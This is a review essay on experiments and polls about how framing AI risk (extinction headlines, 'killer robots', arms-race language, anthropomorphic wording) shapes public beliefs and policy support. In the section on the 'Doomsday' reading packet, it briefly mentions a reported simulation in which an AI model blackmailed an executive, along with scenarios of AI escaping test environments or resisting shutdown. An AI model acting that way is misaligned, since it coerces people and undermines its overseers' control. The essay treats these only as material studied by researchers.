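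Another question, about whether scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before they release more AI applications, came closer to licensing. The risk article raised agreement with this idea by 0.31 points. This would require proof of safety before release, but the question didn't specify who should check the proof or what should happen to a company that ignores the requirement. The same article slightly lowered confidence that science can solve problems, so readers may have wanted more precaution while having less trust in the people who would provide it.

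A warning about electricity use produced a similar pattern. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) divided 2,142 Americans into a control group and four groups that each read a short text. Two of the texts said that AI could cut energy use in buildings. The other two warned that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of entire nations, and that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does in a year. One text of each kind cited a scientist and the other a news article, but the source made little difference to people's answers.

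On a scale from −100 to 100, the warning lowered people's view of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points. If the warning had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 5 times in 100, which researchers usually consider borderline. If the groups were about equal in size, the effect on support for regulation was again a d of about 0.1.

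The two experiments used different topics and scales, but their results can be compared as shares of each scale's full length. In Palm's experiment, the warning moved beliefs about AI's effects by 13 percent of the scale and support for regulation by 3.5 percent. In Brodeur's, the figures were 15 and 3 percent. Both warnings changed beliefs about AI's effects roughly four or five times as much as they changed support for regulation.

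Several explanations are possible. Support for regulation may already be so high that a warning can't raise it much, and some people who fear AI may also distrust the government. Brodeur's warning also describes a problem without proposing a solution, so readers had to work out for themselves that regulation might help.

Messages had more influence when they matched the policy. In Brodeur's experiment, hopeful texts about saving energy in buildings raised support for subsidizing AI-enabled heating and cooling systems by 15 points, while a warning about AI in general lowered it by only 6. An article about an AI system escaping from its test environment might therefore raise support for containment more than it raises support for regulation in general. But the results don't show that a warning can steer people between two ways of restricting AI. Brodeur and colleagues asked about one policy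 that restricts AI companies and one that encourages the use of AI, and anybody who came to like AI less would probably favor the first more and the second less.

### Headlines about the end of humanity

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) studied the effects of headlines about existential risk, the possibility that AI could escape human control and destroy humanity. Its three experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Different groups read about AI's existential risks, present-day harms or benefits in five headlines, each with its opening lines, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

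The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present-day harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, a complaint close to Garzón's objection to the monster metaphor. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present-day harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but in the larger third experiment they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. In every group, people thought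 AI was more likely to cause present-day harms than a catastrophe.

This counts against Garzón's worry that fear of the monster crowds out other concerns, but not against a narrower version of it, that people who read about extinction may stay worried about job losses but stop blaming the companies responsible. The first experiment included a petition for responsible AI development, and the second measured support for AI governance. But the main article gives results only for beliefs about risks and benefits, so it doesn't show whether more fear of a catastrophe led to more support for policy.

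*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) also found that a text about AI's dangers changed people's views substantially. A live event may have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the danger from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 percent after a Harvard book event on existential risk. People who were less familiar with the subject changed their estimates more. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the survey had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

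People who believe in a danger may still not act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing the public in a message test with 1,063 people.

### "Killer robots" or "autonomous weapons"

An older experiment comes much closer to isolating the effect of a frightening name. After activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, some critics accused them of scaring the public with science fiction. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, tested the accusation in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans and described the results on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half of the participants answered a question that described weapons in dry military language, and the other half answered one about "lethal robots". A second question asked about support for a ban campaign, which it called the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots"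 for half of the participants and described as a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons for the other half.

The wording made almost no difference to whether people opposed autonomous weapons or supported the campaign to ban them. Overall, 55 percent opposed the weapons and 53 percent supported the campaign, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever name is used for them.

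"Killer robot" is more of a vivid label than a full metaphor, since some of these weapons really are robots that kill. But Carpenter used "lethal robots" in the first question to suggest soldiers rather than weapons, so the experiment is relevant to monster and genie metaphors. The second question is especially useful because it measured support for a particular policy and the frightening phrase was part of the policy's name. In the crime experiments, a metaphor had more influence when the policy's wording echoed it, but Carpenter found no sign of that here. This is a reason to doubt that a name like the AI Kill Switch Act would win much support by itself.

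The experiment could easily have missed a small effect, such as a 3-point rise in support for the ban. With 500 people per version, two percentages near 50 have to differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The label might also have frightened some people and struck others as silly, leaving average support about the same. One reader of Carpenter's post thought such "comic-book like language" would undermine a serious issue, and Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities.

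Carpenter and Kevin Young later analyzed the question more thoroughly. According to their summary for Good Authority, they again found no effect of the "killer robots" label after accounting for other influences on opinion. They also tested whether thinking about science fiction mattered. Before the questions on weapons, they asked half of the participants which science fiction films and series they had seen, and they asked the other half afterwards. The order made no difference overall. But people who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if the questions about films came first. This suggests that mentioning the Terminator could affect fans but no one else. However, fans are a small group and may differ from other people in many other ways.

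Changing the facts had more effect than changing the name. Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, found that support for autonomous weapons rose when he described them as more necessary (*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). This description is an emphasis frame because it gives people a reason to want the weapons. By comparison, the word "killer" may add little to what people already infer from a description of machines choosing whom to shoot.

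The label "killer robots" may have mattered more to journalists than to the public. Carpenter wrote that it seemed to affect media coverage of the campaign, and that activists had chosen it largely to attract the media. A metaphor could help a policy by getting more people to hear about it, but experiments that show every participant a text can't measure that effect.

### How many readers a test would need

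None of these experiments compared the metaphors of a genie, Frankenstein's monster and Pandora's box with each other or with plain wording. Such a test could use six versions of one news report about an escaped AI agent. Five would each use a different metaphor, and the sixth would use plain but equally alarming words. The main practical difficulty is the number of readers the test would need.

Researchers usually plan for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of a given size, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people they need in each group is then approximately

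n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Brodeur and colleagues planned for a d of 0.20, which requires 394 people per group when calculated by a slightly more exact method. Because the effect size is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed. The table shows how many people six groups would need for several effect sizes, taken from AI experiments and from the average for metaphorical words in experiments on politics.

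| Effect size (d) | Where researchers found an effect of about this size | People per group | Total for six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | Hopeful sentence against fearful sentence, 2020 | 540 | 3,300 |
| 0.12 | Risk article's effect on support for regulation, 2024 | 1,090 | 6,500 |
| 0.10 | Fearful sentence against control group, 2020 | 1,570 | 9,400 |
| 0.04 | Metaphorical words against plain words, average for politics | 9,800 | 59,000 |

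The total of 3,300 is probably too low. The effect of 0.17 was the difference between responses to a message that AI would solve many of the world's problems and responses to one that it could end humanity. "Genie" and "monster" are both warnings, so responses to them should differ less. Comparing five metaphors with the same control group also increases the chance of at least one false positive. If the researchers lowered the risk of a false positive to 1 percent for each comparison, they would need about 810 people per group, or 4,900 in total, to detect the same effect.

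Testing whether a metaphor raises support for one policy more than another takes even more people. Suppose the genie version raised support for containment by a d of 0.17 and support for licensing by 0.10. The researchers would have to detect a difference of only 0.07 between the two effects. If people's answers about the two policies were moderately correlated (0.5), this would take about 3,200 readers per version, or 19,000 for all six.

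With a budget for 3,300 readers, it would therefore make more sense to compare one metaphor with plain wording. Each version would then have 1,650 readers, enough to detect an effect of about 0.1 on support for a single policy. The researchers could also repeat the metaphor throughout the article, as columnists often do, to make a detectable effect more likely.

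## Experiments and polls on the AI arms race

The arms race metaphor can increase support for either acceleration or a treaty, so a fair test has to measure support for both. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured both in a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Pollsters have since asked Americans how much they care about being ahead of China in AI and what they would give up for it.

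### Three arguments about one race

All participants in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, and that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for purposes such as surveillance, autonomous weapons and propaganda. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. The other participants, in groups of about 500, also read one of three longer texts.

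In the nationalist text, military and technology leaders urged the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. The text quoted a leaked memo that compared China's plans to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The war-risk text warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they could not fully understand or control, and that an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's prediction that competition over AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war. The common-humanity text repeated the warning about military AI word for word but ended with Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, though researchers could also "create AI for the good of the world".

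Participants then rated two policies, in random order, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if the United States had to give up some advantages. Cooperation could mean common safety standards or joint work between research labs.

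The table gives results calculated from the answers that Zhang and Dafoe published. The averages exclude people who answered "I don't know", about 13 percent of the sample on each question.

| Text | Agreed with military investment | Agreed with cooperation | Average for investment | Average for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 49% | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
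| War risk | 46% | 50% | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk text had a reliable effect, and only on military investment. It lowered average support by 0.19 points (d of about 0.16), which is close to the gap between the hopeful and fearful sentences in Bingaman's survey. The share of people who agreed with the policy fell by 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent.

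Zhang and Dafoe write that the war-risk text lowered agreement "by 27%", which is easy to misread as a fall of 27 percentage points. It is probably the relative fall in the average score. Researchers often fill in a "don't know" with the average answer of the whole sample. With the gaps filled in this way, the average is 0.613 in the control group and 0.446 in the war-risk group:

(0.613 − 0.446) / 0.613 ≈ 27 percent

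A percentage like this depends heavily on the control group's average. If that average had been 0.2, the same small fall would have been more than 80 percent. Zhang and Dafoe give a better sense of the effect's size in their summary, where they write that the text "slightly decreases" support for military investment.

Oddly, the common-humanity text had no such effect, although it contained the same warning about runaway escalation. The two texts differed only in their quotations. The common-humanity text quoted Hawking, who spoke about AI in general and ended hopefully. The other quoted Musk, who blamed a future war on competition between nations, which gives readers a direct reason to oppose an arms build-up. The result could also be due to chance. Zhang and Dafoe compared three texts with the control group on two policies. Even if none of the texts had any effect, there would be roughly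 a one-in-ten chance that at least one of the six comparisons would look this strong.

The control group rated military investment slightly above cooperation, while the war-risk group rated cooperation clearly higher. The reversal came mostly from a drop in support for investment, as support for cooperation barely rose. If the effect is real, it is one of the few signs that a text about AI can change which policy people prefer.

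The nationalist text did not raise support for military investment, and any increase the experiment missed was probably smaller than 0.1 points. One likely reason is that all participants had already seen the argument, because the opening paragraph described China's spending and the question mentioned the danger of falling behind.

### What the experiment leaves out

Even the control group read the phrase "arms race" three times, once in the opening paragraph and once in each of the two policy questions. Zhang and Dafoe therefore compared arguments made within the metaphor and did not test the metaphor itself. If the phrase raised support for military investment by 10 points in every group, the differences between the four groups would have been the same.

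To test the arms race metaphor, the researchers would need a second version of the opening paragraph, in which the United States and China are simply investing billions of dollars in the same systems. They would also have to remove the phrase from the policy questions. Results from any such comparison in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. In a few online pilots with about 40 people each, some participants imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough there. These pilots were far too small to be conclusive, and they tested a whole crisis scenario rather than a phrase.

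Zhang and Dafoe did test one change of wording in the same survey, asking people whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. About 82 percent agreed overall, and the choice of term made no reliable difference, although "robots" might remind more people of films about killer machines. Agreement was so high that a more frightening word had little room to raise it.

The policies in the arms race experiment also differ from most of those in the debate over AI safety. Military investment would speed up AI development, and only the "common safety standards" mentioned under cooperation would limit what companies build. Respondents who supported shared standards but opposed American labs working with Chinese ones had to give a single answer to both.

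### Wanting to race and to cooperate

People who favored one policy were about as likely as anyone else to favor the other. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means people treated the policies as exact opposites. Among those who read the war-risk text it was −0.12, so the warning may have made the trade-off between the policies a little clearer. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone warning about the dangers of an arms race has to explain this trade-off.

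They also report that 29 percent of the people who favored cooperation favored more military investment too. That figure looks too low. The two answers were nearly unrelated, and about 55 percent of people with an opinion supported investment, so roughly the same share of those who favored cooperation should have supported it. The 29 percent may instead be the share of everyone with an opinion who supported both policies, which would be about 31 percent if the answers were completely unrelated (0.55 × 0.57 ≈ 0.31). Either way, a few hundred of the 2,000 participants wanted both.

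Supporting both arms talks and military spending can be consistent. A country can build weapons while it negotiates limits on them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades, and it may want insurance in case the talks fail. Zhang and Dafoe asked participants how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on several AI problems. The average estimate was 48 percent for making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and 40 percent for preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy. People who think a treaty has about an even chance of success have a reason to support both the talks and the military budget.

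People who fear AI don't always oppose its military uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, who judged six military uses of AI. Those who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of these uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. This is a correlation, so it doesn't contradict the experiment in which one warning lowered support for military investment. The correlation would make sense if some people think AI is most dangerous when only a rival country has it.

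### How much Americans want to lead

Most Americans say U.S. leadership in AI is important when pollsters ask only about that. In spring 2025, RAND surveyed 2,000 people, and 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, including 37 percent who gave it a 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public appears to regard winning the race as a "top national priority".

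The 72 percent depends on RAND's cutoff for "important." If only scores of 8 or more count, the figure is 56 percent. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, using verbal answer choices instead of a numerical scale. According to its report *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent called American leadership "extremely" or "very" important, 34 percent "somewhat" important, and 22 percent "not too" or "not at all" important. Enthusiasm may have declined in the year between the surveys, but the different answer scales alone could explain the gap.

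People can also call a goal important without considering it a priority, since they can rate every goal as important. In September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults to rate several goals for the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which came last of the six goals that Ortutay and Sanders mention.

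Republicans care more than Democrats about the AI race. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners called American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the parties also differed over competition with other countries in the AP-NORC poll, but that similar shares of both wanted the government to prioritize human control. In the same poll, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly. Many Republicans therefore seem to want their country to win the race even though they think AI is developing too quickly.

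RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were neither more nor less worried about China taking the lead. RAND's explanation is that worry about Chinese leadership comes from people's general view of China rather than from fears about AI. If so, a vivid article about an AI arms race may do little to increase that worry, whether or not readers already distrust China.

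### What people would give up to stay ahead

Opponents of AI rules constantly cite competition with China, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats the arms race story as a political tool for keeping regulation weak. Several pollsters have checked whether voters accept the argument.

In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the lead over China. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them favored stricter rules than opposed them. The company got a similar result in March 2025, when the stated downside was that American companies would be less competitive globally.

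A majority of voters in the March 2025 survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's AI development. As in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, people supported two policies that may conflict, but Change Research then made them choose between the two.

One reason so many people chose rules may be that they expect little good from AI, and so have little reason to mind coming second in the race. In February 2026, Change Research found that 70 percent of voters thought AI would make their lives somewhat or very different within five years. Of these, 43 percent expected the change to be negative and 25 percent positive.

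Another reason may be that many people don't believe the United States has a lead to lose. In Pew Research Center's survey, only 12 percent of Americans thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36 percent thought China was ahead and 33 percent weren't sure. Pollsters could check this by first asking who is ahead and then reporting each group's answers on the trade-off separately.

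In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports an even larger majority in a Fox News poll, with 8 in 10 registered voters favoring a careful approach to managing AI's potential risks and 2 in 10 preferring rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" may have attracted some voters who would oppose any particular rule, since few people like to think of themselves as careless. The choice was also about the general pace of development, and a voter could want companies to be careful without wanting a law.

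Some polls have sponsors with a stake in the results. A March 2026 survey found that guardrails for AI were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members' work AI threatens, commissioned the survey. Polls by news organizations and universities found similar results, so the sponsor probably didn't create this finding, but it may have influenced which questions were asked and published.

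### How a forced choice differs from an experiment

A forced-choice poll asks everyone the same question and makes them pick one option. This helps show what people would give up, because they can't answer that both goals are important. But their answers depend on which alternative the pollster offers.

The AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls and research on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. In its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63 percent preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems to no regulation, but only 21 percent preferred the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Support for banning local data centers likewise fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative changed from data centers without AI rules to data centers with them. Reporting any of these figures as "support for a ban" without stating the alternative would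 be misleading.

Polls about China usually leave out the option of both countries accepting the same limits. A voter who has to choose between stricter American rules and the American lead can't choose rules that would also bind China. Discussing an earlier poll, Daniel Colson, the institute's executive director, told TIME that voters wanted "some third way" between stopping AI and giving companies free rein. In the June 2026 survey, 55 percent supported coordinating standards with allies and 26 percent opposed it. Zhang and Dafoe asked instead about cooperating with China.

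The table shows how much the questions differed.

| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Importance of American leadership, from 0 to 10, with no stated cost | 72% gave it 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Importance of American leadership, in words, with no stated cost | 43% said extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, reported by Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | Competing with China, as one of several goals | Slightly under half said extremely or very important |
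| Change Research, reported by Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, or keeping the lead over China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Fox News, reported by Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for the careful approach |
| Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

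The polls in the table can't show whether mentioning China reduces support for safety rules. Quinnipiac didn't mention China and found the highest support, but the polls also differ in date, sample and proposed policy, any of which could explain the gap of a few points. Only randomly assigning respondents to different wordings could rule out these explanations, and none of the results in the table comes from such an experiment.

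None of these polls shows how the arms race metaphor affects opinion, either. The reported questions are about who leads and who stays ahead, which are also race metaphors, though so familiar that few people would notice them. Even respondents who reject the idea of a race have to answer in those terms. A version of the Change Research question without the metaphor might refer to stricter rules "even if Chinese companies end up with more capable AI systems than American ones".

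In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomly vary the features of policy packages and ask people to judge them, which shows how much each feature adds to a package's appeal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one on AI rules in seven countries. It also reports that general support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, a group that includes both supposed rivals in the arms race. A future version could include "China adopts the same rule" as a feature to measure how much of the resistance to regulation comes from the fear of being the only country to slow down.

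Splitting the sample of an ordinary poll would be cheaper. Half of the voters could choose between stricter rules and "keeping the lead over China in AI", and the other half between stricter rules and "winning the AI arms race with China". With a sample as large as Change Research's in April 2026, each half would have about 1,350 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of 5 or 6 percentage points.

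## Experiments on describing AI as an agent, and who gets the blame

Metaphors that compare AI to a genie or a monster describe it as acting on its own, whereas governments and companies run an arms race. Readers who picture AI as a genie or a monster may blame the machine when something goes wrong, and may think it less fair for a law to make its developer pay. Columnists who treat *Frankenstein* as a lesson about makers hope readers will blame the developer instead.

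Researchers have tested this with milder language than "genie" or "monster". They compare mechanical descriptions of AI with anthropomorphic ones, which attribute human abilities or traits to a system, for example by saying it "thinks" or "decides".

### The same facts in two kinds of language

Betty Li Hou and colleagues came closest to a clean test in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they had American adults without a computer science background read seven or eight pages about AI, and kept the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test.

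Four of the five reading packets were neutral about AI. Two explained large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two explained recommendation systems, which companies such as Netflix use to suggest what to watch. The two packets on each technology had the same content but were worded differently. One packet on language models said that nobody fully understands how they "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

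Hou and colleagues changed both the verbs and the grammar. "AI is crafting content" uses a verb that usually describes people and makes AI the one acting, while "AI is being used to produce content" does neither. The change in grammar seems more relevant to liability, because the version in which AI isn't the one acting often names a company. For example, recommendation systems "make predictions" about what people might buy in one version, and companies use the systems to make those predictions in the other.

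Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, the effectiveness of safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society. For the responsibility questions, they read short scenarios, such as one about a restaurant chatbot that gives a customer wrong information about allergies. They ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3).

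The wording made little or no difference. Among people who read about language models, developers' average rank went from 2.06 to 2.09 with the human-like text and from 1.97 to 2.01 with the mechanical text.

### What the Bayes factors mean

An ordinary significance test can't tell the absence of an effect from one too small to detect. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

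Bayes factor for no effect = (probability of the data if wording has no effect) / (probability of the data if wording has some effect)

For developers' responsibility, with both technologies combined, the Bayes factor was 6.36. The answers were about six times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had one. Somebody who began by giving each hypothesis a 50 percent chance should now give "no effect" a chance of

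6.36 / (6.36 + 1) ≈ 86 percent.

By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the Bayes factor for no effect was above 3. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

Whether the second hypothesis holds depends on the definition of "some effect". Hou and colleagues treated an eighth of the answer scale as a typical effect, which is a quarter of a rank in the responsibility questions. That is large for this field. In the experiment by Palm and colleagues, a whole article on AI's risks moved support for regulation by only 3.5 percent of the scale.

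Hou and colleagues also halved the effect size they assumed to be typical. The Bayes factor for developers' responsibility then fell from 4.91 to 2.60 for language models and from 3.63 to 1.95 for recommendation systems, making both results inconclusive. The experiment is good evidence against a sizeable effect but weak evidence against a very small one. With about 360 readers for each kind of wording, it could reliably detect a d of about 0.2, whereas metaphorical words have had an average effect of 0.04 in experiments on politics.

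### The "Doomsday" packet

The remaining 97 people read a packet that Hou and colleagues call "Doomsday". It contains excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and a report by Anthropic on a model that blackmailed an executive in a simulation. According to one passage, AI may soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". There was no version of the packet without this comparison, so the results show only the effect of the packet as a whole.

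After reading it, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of 147,324 in favor of a change. Their confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 36.87. For developers' responsibility, the evidence favored no change, with a Bayes factor of only 3.27. If Hou and colleagues had assumed a typical effect half as large, that Bayes factor would have been roughly 1.8, which is inconclusive.

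These results compare the same people before and after reading, without a control group. This matters more because the questions on responsibility, loss of control and safety testing changed. For example, people said before reading whether they agreed that AI can influence opinions and decisions, and afterwards whether they agreed with the much stronger claim that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off.

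Agreement with the statements about losing control fell by 0.14 points in the Doomsday group, which read about rogue AI. It fell even further in the four groups with neutral packets, probably because the later statements were harder to accept, so the Doomsday packet did not necessarily make people less worried. Hou and colleagues assigned the packets at random, so the four neutral groups can serve as a rough control. The table uses the averages they published.

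| Outcome | Change in the Doomsday group | Average change in the four neutral groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of AI's effect on society | −0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |
| Confidence in safety testing | −0.32 | +0.18 | −0.50 |
| Agreement that humans may lose control | −0.14 | −0.55 | +0.41 |
| Developers' rank (higher means less responsible) | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

Doomsday readers became more worried about losing control than the other groups did, an effect that did not show up in the before-and-after test. The packet also reduced confidence in safety testing more than the original figure suggests. Some of these gaps could come from the neutral packets, since an article about film recommendations may be reassuring. The result for developers hardly changes.

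The packet may not have changed developers' rank because it gives readers reason to blame both AI systems that might "go rogue" and developers who put speed before safety. The scenarios may also matter, since they are about homework, budget memos and restaurant opening hours, and in most of them a person relies on an AI system's answer without checking it. Reading about a blackmailing AI gives people little reason to judge a careless memo differently. None of the scenarios involves a system that escapes or resists its makers, the kind of case that a genie or monster brings to mind.

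Participants also described one picture of a chatbot conversation before reading and a different one afterward, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" that people used more such phrases after the Doomsday packet. But their Bayes factor is 2.671, which is inconclusive on their own scale, and in the next paragraph they call a slightly higher figure, 2.893, weak evidence. Either the number or the word "strong" must be a mistake. The change of picture could also have affected the descriptions. So it isn't clear that frightening texts make people describe AI in more human terms.

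### "Dr. A.I." makes an error

In stories about people, grammar has affected how much readers blame someone for an accident. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment about a Mrs. Smith, who grabbed a napkin in an accident that set a tablecloth on fire. People blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, if they read that she "toppled the candle" than if they read that "the candle toppled". Another team later replicated the result.

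Petersen and Almor applied the idea to AI with 122 students at the University of South Carolina. They all read that Dr. A.I., a chatbot made by the company Health A.I., had recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people went to the hospital and one died. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were, from 1 to 100.

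On average, students held the AI almost equally responsible in both versions (49.9 in the agent version and 49.1 in the instrument version). A difference appeared only when Petersen and Almor took experience into account. Students with little experience of AI held it more responsible in the agent version, while students with more experience did not. Chance alone would produce a result this large about 3 times in 100 (z = 2.13, p = 0.032). Petersen and Almor suggest that people who don't know how a system works take their explanation from the text, while experienced people already have one.

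That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With about 60 students per version, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.5 or larger, and Petersen and Almor tested several combinations of wording, experience and target of blame. Even the "experienced" students were mostly beginners, since half of the sample rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100. The versions also differ in more than grammar, because only the agent version contains the word "error", so only its readers were told outright that something was at fault.

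The result about the company would matter more for liability. Petersen and Almor report that students held Health A.I. less responsible in the agent version, and that this effect was stronger among more experienced students. Their published figures don't fit that description well. The company's average rating was slightly higher in the agent version (72.1) than in the instrument version (69.3). In their statistical model, the wording has a negative effect (z = −2.01) but its interaction with experience is positive (z = 2.42), so the effect should shrink as experience rises and eventually reverse.

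If Petersen and Almor coded the two versions consistently, their figures would mean that inexperienced students blamed the company more when the text described the AI as an agent. The data are public, so other researchers can check this, but until someone does, the experiment is poor evidence that agent wording protects companies from blame.

### Companions, tools and toddlers

Calling AI a companion makes it seem more human. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues showed Americans a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as companions, tools or machines. A control group saw no video. Afterwards, 470 people rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

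The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings of emotional capacities rose from 1.62 to 2.15, so most people still thought language models have little emotional life. Chen and colleagues got a similar result from 604 new participants nine months later, in August 2025.

The videos had less effect on what people did. In the second experiment, participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta about 77 percent of the time after the companion video, 74 percent after the tool video and 76 percent with no video. These differences could easily be due to chance. However, people who saw the machine video were less likely than others to accept an answer that contradicted itself.

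In the first experiment, people trusted the output of language models more after the tool video (4.77 out of 7) than after the companion video (4.31), so "tool" was not simply the cautious description. People may expect a tool to work even though it has no intentions. Chen and colleagues didn't ask participants whom they would blame for a mistake, but calling AI a tool could plausibly lead people to blame its user, its manufacturer or both.

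Designers were interested in metaphors for chatbots before ChatGPT. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to plan a trip with a chatbot described as modeled on a "toddler", an "inexperienced teenager", a "trained professional travel assistant" or a "shrewd travel executive". The answers actually came from a hired worker who didn't know which description the participant had seen.

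Before the conversation, people expected a service described as a professional or an executive to be easier to use than one described as a toddler or a teenager (3.10 against 2.41 on a five-point scale). After it, they rated the service higher if it had been described as a toddler or a teenager (4.02 against 3.58), although the service was the same. Khadpe and colleagues concluded that people judge a system by how it compares with what they expected.

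A metaphor's effect can reverse once people have used the product. In Chen's second experiment, people who watched the companion video just after working with Theta's answers credited language models with less thinking ability than people who only watched the video. Readers of a news story about a runaway AI agent usually can't test the description against their own use of the agent, but most of them have tried a chatbot.

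The toddler metaphor also shows that describing AI as having a will of its own needn't excuse anybody, because when a toddler breaks a vase in a shop, people look for the parent.

### Why the results differ

Neither Hou's experiment nor the Dr. A.I. experiment found that human-like wording made people hold AI more responsible on average. The results differ only for inexperienced readers, which could be due to chance or to who took part. About 89 percent of Hou's participants had used a chatbot, so many may already have had the knowledge that Petersen and Almor think protects people from the effects of agent wording. Hou and colleagues recorded participants' familiarity with AI, but they don't report whether the wording had more effect on the least familiar.

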